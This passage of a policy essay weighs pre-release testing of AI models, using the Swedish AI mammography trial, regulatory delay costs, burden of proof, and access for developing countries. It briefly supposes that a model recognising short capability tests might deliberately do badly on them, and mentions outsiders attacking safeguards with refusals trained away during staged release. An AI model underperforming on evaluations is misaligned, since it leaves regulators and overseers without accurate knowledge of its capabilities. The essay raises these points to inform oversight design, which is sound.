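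Some benefits, however, become clear only because someone checked first. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Two radiologists read every scan in the other group. Gommers and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*

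In one trial, radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI cut reading work by 44 per cent (ecancer, 2026).

The slowest part of the trial was also the most important for safety. The researchers had to wait up to two years to check whether the software was finding harmless tumours but missing aggressive ones, which would then appear between screenings. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, a reassuring difference, though not a statistically significant one. A hospital can now adopt the software without relying on the manufacturer's claims.

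Some women outside the trial probably lost the chance of an earlier diagnosis while the researchers collected evidence. The trial began recruiting in 2021 and took almost five years to produce its full results. Out of every 1,000 women with cancer, screening with AI would have found the disease in about 67 more than screening without it.

The trial is better evidence for supervised use than for withholding a product until it passes its checks. The software helped real patients from the start, and the researchers could have stopped the trial if it had gone badly. Misuse is harder to study because attackers won't volunteer for trials and most of their victims never agreed to take part.

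Regulators may also delay too much because people notice the harm from a bad approval more than the harm from a delay. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, nearly all of them outside the United States, and Kelsey received a medal from President Kennedy. When a lifesaving drug arrives a year late, nobody can name the patients it would have saved. An AI regulator would also be blamed more for bad approvals than for delays, so it should have to publish how many models it delayed and how many of its alarms proved false.

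### Who has to prove what

At the 2025 debate, the American representative dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation that endangers progress. A milder objection that deserves an answer is that governments don't know how much today's models help attackers, so a strict rule based on a guess could cost a lot and achieve nothing.

Requiring a test is a reasonable response to this ignorance because it produces evidence before anyone decides whether to restrict the model. But test results are often inconclusive, and the decision then depends on who has to prove what.

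The Geneva proposal needs a threshold, such as failing any model that more than doubles a novice's chance of success at laboratory tasks. The plausible range from the 2025 laboratory trial, 0.74 to 2.62, includes values on both sides of that threshold, so the trial could not have proved that the models passed or failed. The models could therefore have been blocked if their developers had to prove they were below the threshold, or released if a regulator had to prove they were above it.

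One sensible rule would be to put the burden of proof on the developer when the harm would be permanent and on the regulator otherwise. A developer would have to show that a model doesn't help people make a pathogen, but a regulator that wanted to stop a model because of fraud would have to produce the evidence. The developer's burden should still have a limit, so lawmakers would have to define what level of risk is low enough.

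### Large firms, foreign rivals and governments

A mandatory review favours companies that can afford one. If a review cost $20 million, it would take 0.05 per cent of yearly revenue from a company earning $40 billion and 40 per cent from one earning $50 million. Altman and Amodei, who asked for common standards, run two of the companies best able to meet them. The American representative warned in 2025 that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, and Delangue told the Council in 2026 that he feared powerful AI in a few hands more than powerful AI itself.

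The largest developers' stake in the standards is a reason to keep those companies from writing the tests, though it doesn't make the standards a bad idea. Governments could also fund the reviews with a levy on AI revenue, so that the largest developers cover most of the cost. That would be safer than exempting small companies altogether.

If only one country delays its models, customers may buy from another. Kratsios's argument against pausing is reasonable here, since Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the leading American ones, and a long enough delay would eliminate that lead. But testing before release doesn't stop research. The developer can keep using the model internally and start training the next one, so it mainly loses a month of sales. A rule against building a model without prior evidence, as Altman suggested, would slow research directly and has a much greater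 need for agreement between countries. A government can also apply its release test to every model sold in its market, including foreign ones, though not to a foreign model that people download.

Governments could abuse the power to hold back a model. China's assessments cover political content as well as safety, and an American administration could delay a model from a company it disliked. The American representative warned that overregulation makes it more likely that people will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". A narrow law would reduce the risk of abuse by listing the harms a regulator may consider, requiring written reasons and letting the developer appeal to a court.

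Early checks help protect privacy because testers can examine a model without reading any customer's conversations. But finding developers who skip the test might require surveillance, such as tracking chips and inspecting data centres. The easiest way to limit this surveillance is to apply the rule only to models that take a great deal of computing to train, but this would miss smaller ones.

### Countries without a testing laboratory

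Developing countries gave the Security Council reasons both to want strict checks on AI and to distrust whoever runs them. In 2025 Panama asked for independent audits of AI systems. Sierra Leone wanted a global framework to limit the power of the few countries and companies that control the technology. Algeria's foreign minister said Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for testing AI, especially for military use, and Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism".

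The Algerian minister also gave figures that show how hard it would be for most African states to do their own testing. He said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, and that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary rules on information technology.

If the American, British and Chinese governments decide which models are safe, they will test for the dangers they worry about, perhaps only in their own languages. Releases might also reach poorer countries last, since a company has little reason to pay for a separate review in a small market.

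Countries could avoid most of the repeated reviews by accepting one another's test results, as long as each could see how the others had tested the model. The Geneva co-leads suggest trying this with a few regulatory "sandboxes", supervised trials in which several countries would test a system together. Financial regulators already do something similar. President Macron of France told the General Assembly that countries must build the capacity to audit models themselves instead of relying on a few private companies. For a small state, a shared regional laboratory would be more realistic. The co-leads have proposed a trust fund to pay for taking part in meetings, and it could be extended to help pay for the laboratory, since attending is of limited use to a government that can't check what the others tell it.

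### Rules that cost less time

Most of these objections weaken as the delay shortens. The next table uses the earlier figures of 20 models a year, a cost of $1 billion for each month a model is delayed, and a false alarm in one of every five full reviews.

| Rule | Yearly cost of delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A month's review for every model | $44 billion | Harmless models wait as long as dangerous ones |
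| The same, with false alarms resolved in two months instead of six | $28 billion | Hurried reviewers make mistakes |
| The same as the first rule, but vetted users get the model immediately | $31 billion | A vetted user may be the attacker |
| Two days' screening for every model, then a month's review for the riskiest four | $10 billion | The screening may miss a dangerous model |
| Screening, faster decisions and early access together | $5 billion | All three weaknesses |

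The combined rule costs about an eighth as much as the first one, so it would break even with a disaster an eighth as large, provided it still caught as many dangerous models. This estimate assumes that early access preserves 30 per cent of a model's value during the wait. The share might be higher where the risk is hacking, because the first users could include the people who repair hospital and bank software.

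An AI regulator could scale its checks to risk, as the Swedish radiologists did when they gave a second reading only to the scans with the highest scores. It would need a quick test that rarely passes a dangerous model, even if it sends many harmless ones for a full review. Short tests of biology and hacking skills would work better than a compute threshold, although a model that recognised them might deliberately do badly.

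A deadline stops a regulator from delaying a model indefinitely, but it can push reviewers into a poor decision. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the US drug regulator approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, though the regulator disputed their data.

The law also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. If the model is then approved automatically, a developer can benefit from delays outside the regulator's control. For example, a 30-day deadline could have passed during the UK institute's pause in hacking tests. If the model is refused automatically, the deadline doesn't protect the developer from delay. A compromise would be to allow one extension of fixed length, require the regulator to publish its reasons, and limit the model to vetted users until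 the extension ends.

Developers already give vetted users early access to some hacking and biology capabilities in their models. A government rule could set the same criteria for everyone and let rejected applicants appeal. It would also have to admit defenders in countries that the companies' own programmes exclude.

In a staged release, a developer lets a small share of its customers use a model first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This saves less time than giving vetted users early access, but real customers may reveal dangers that laboratory tests missed. It works only if someone looks for misuse during the first stage and can stop the second. The first customers also need to be varied, because a trial limited to software companies will reveal little about how the model might help a fraudster.

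Staged release is most useful for open-weight models, because publishing the weights is irreversible. The developer could offer the model through its own service for three months, let outsiders attack its safeguards with the refusals trained away, and publish the weights only if the results were acceptable. During those months it could still withdraw the model. Researchers and companies that need to run the model on their own computers would have to wait until the weights were published, and people in countries where the developer doesn't sell its service would have no access until then.
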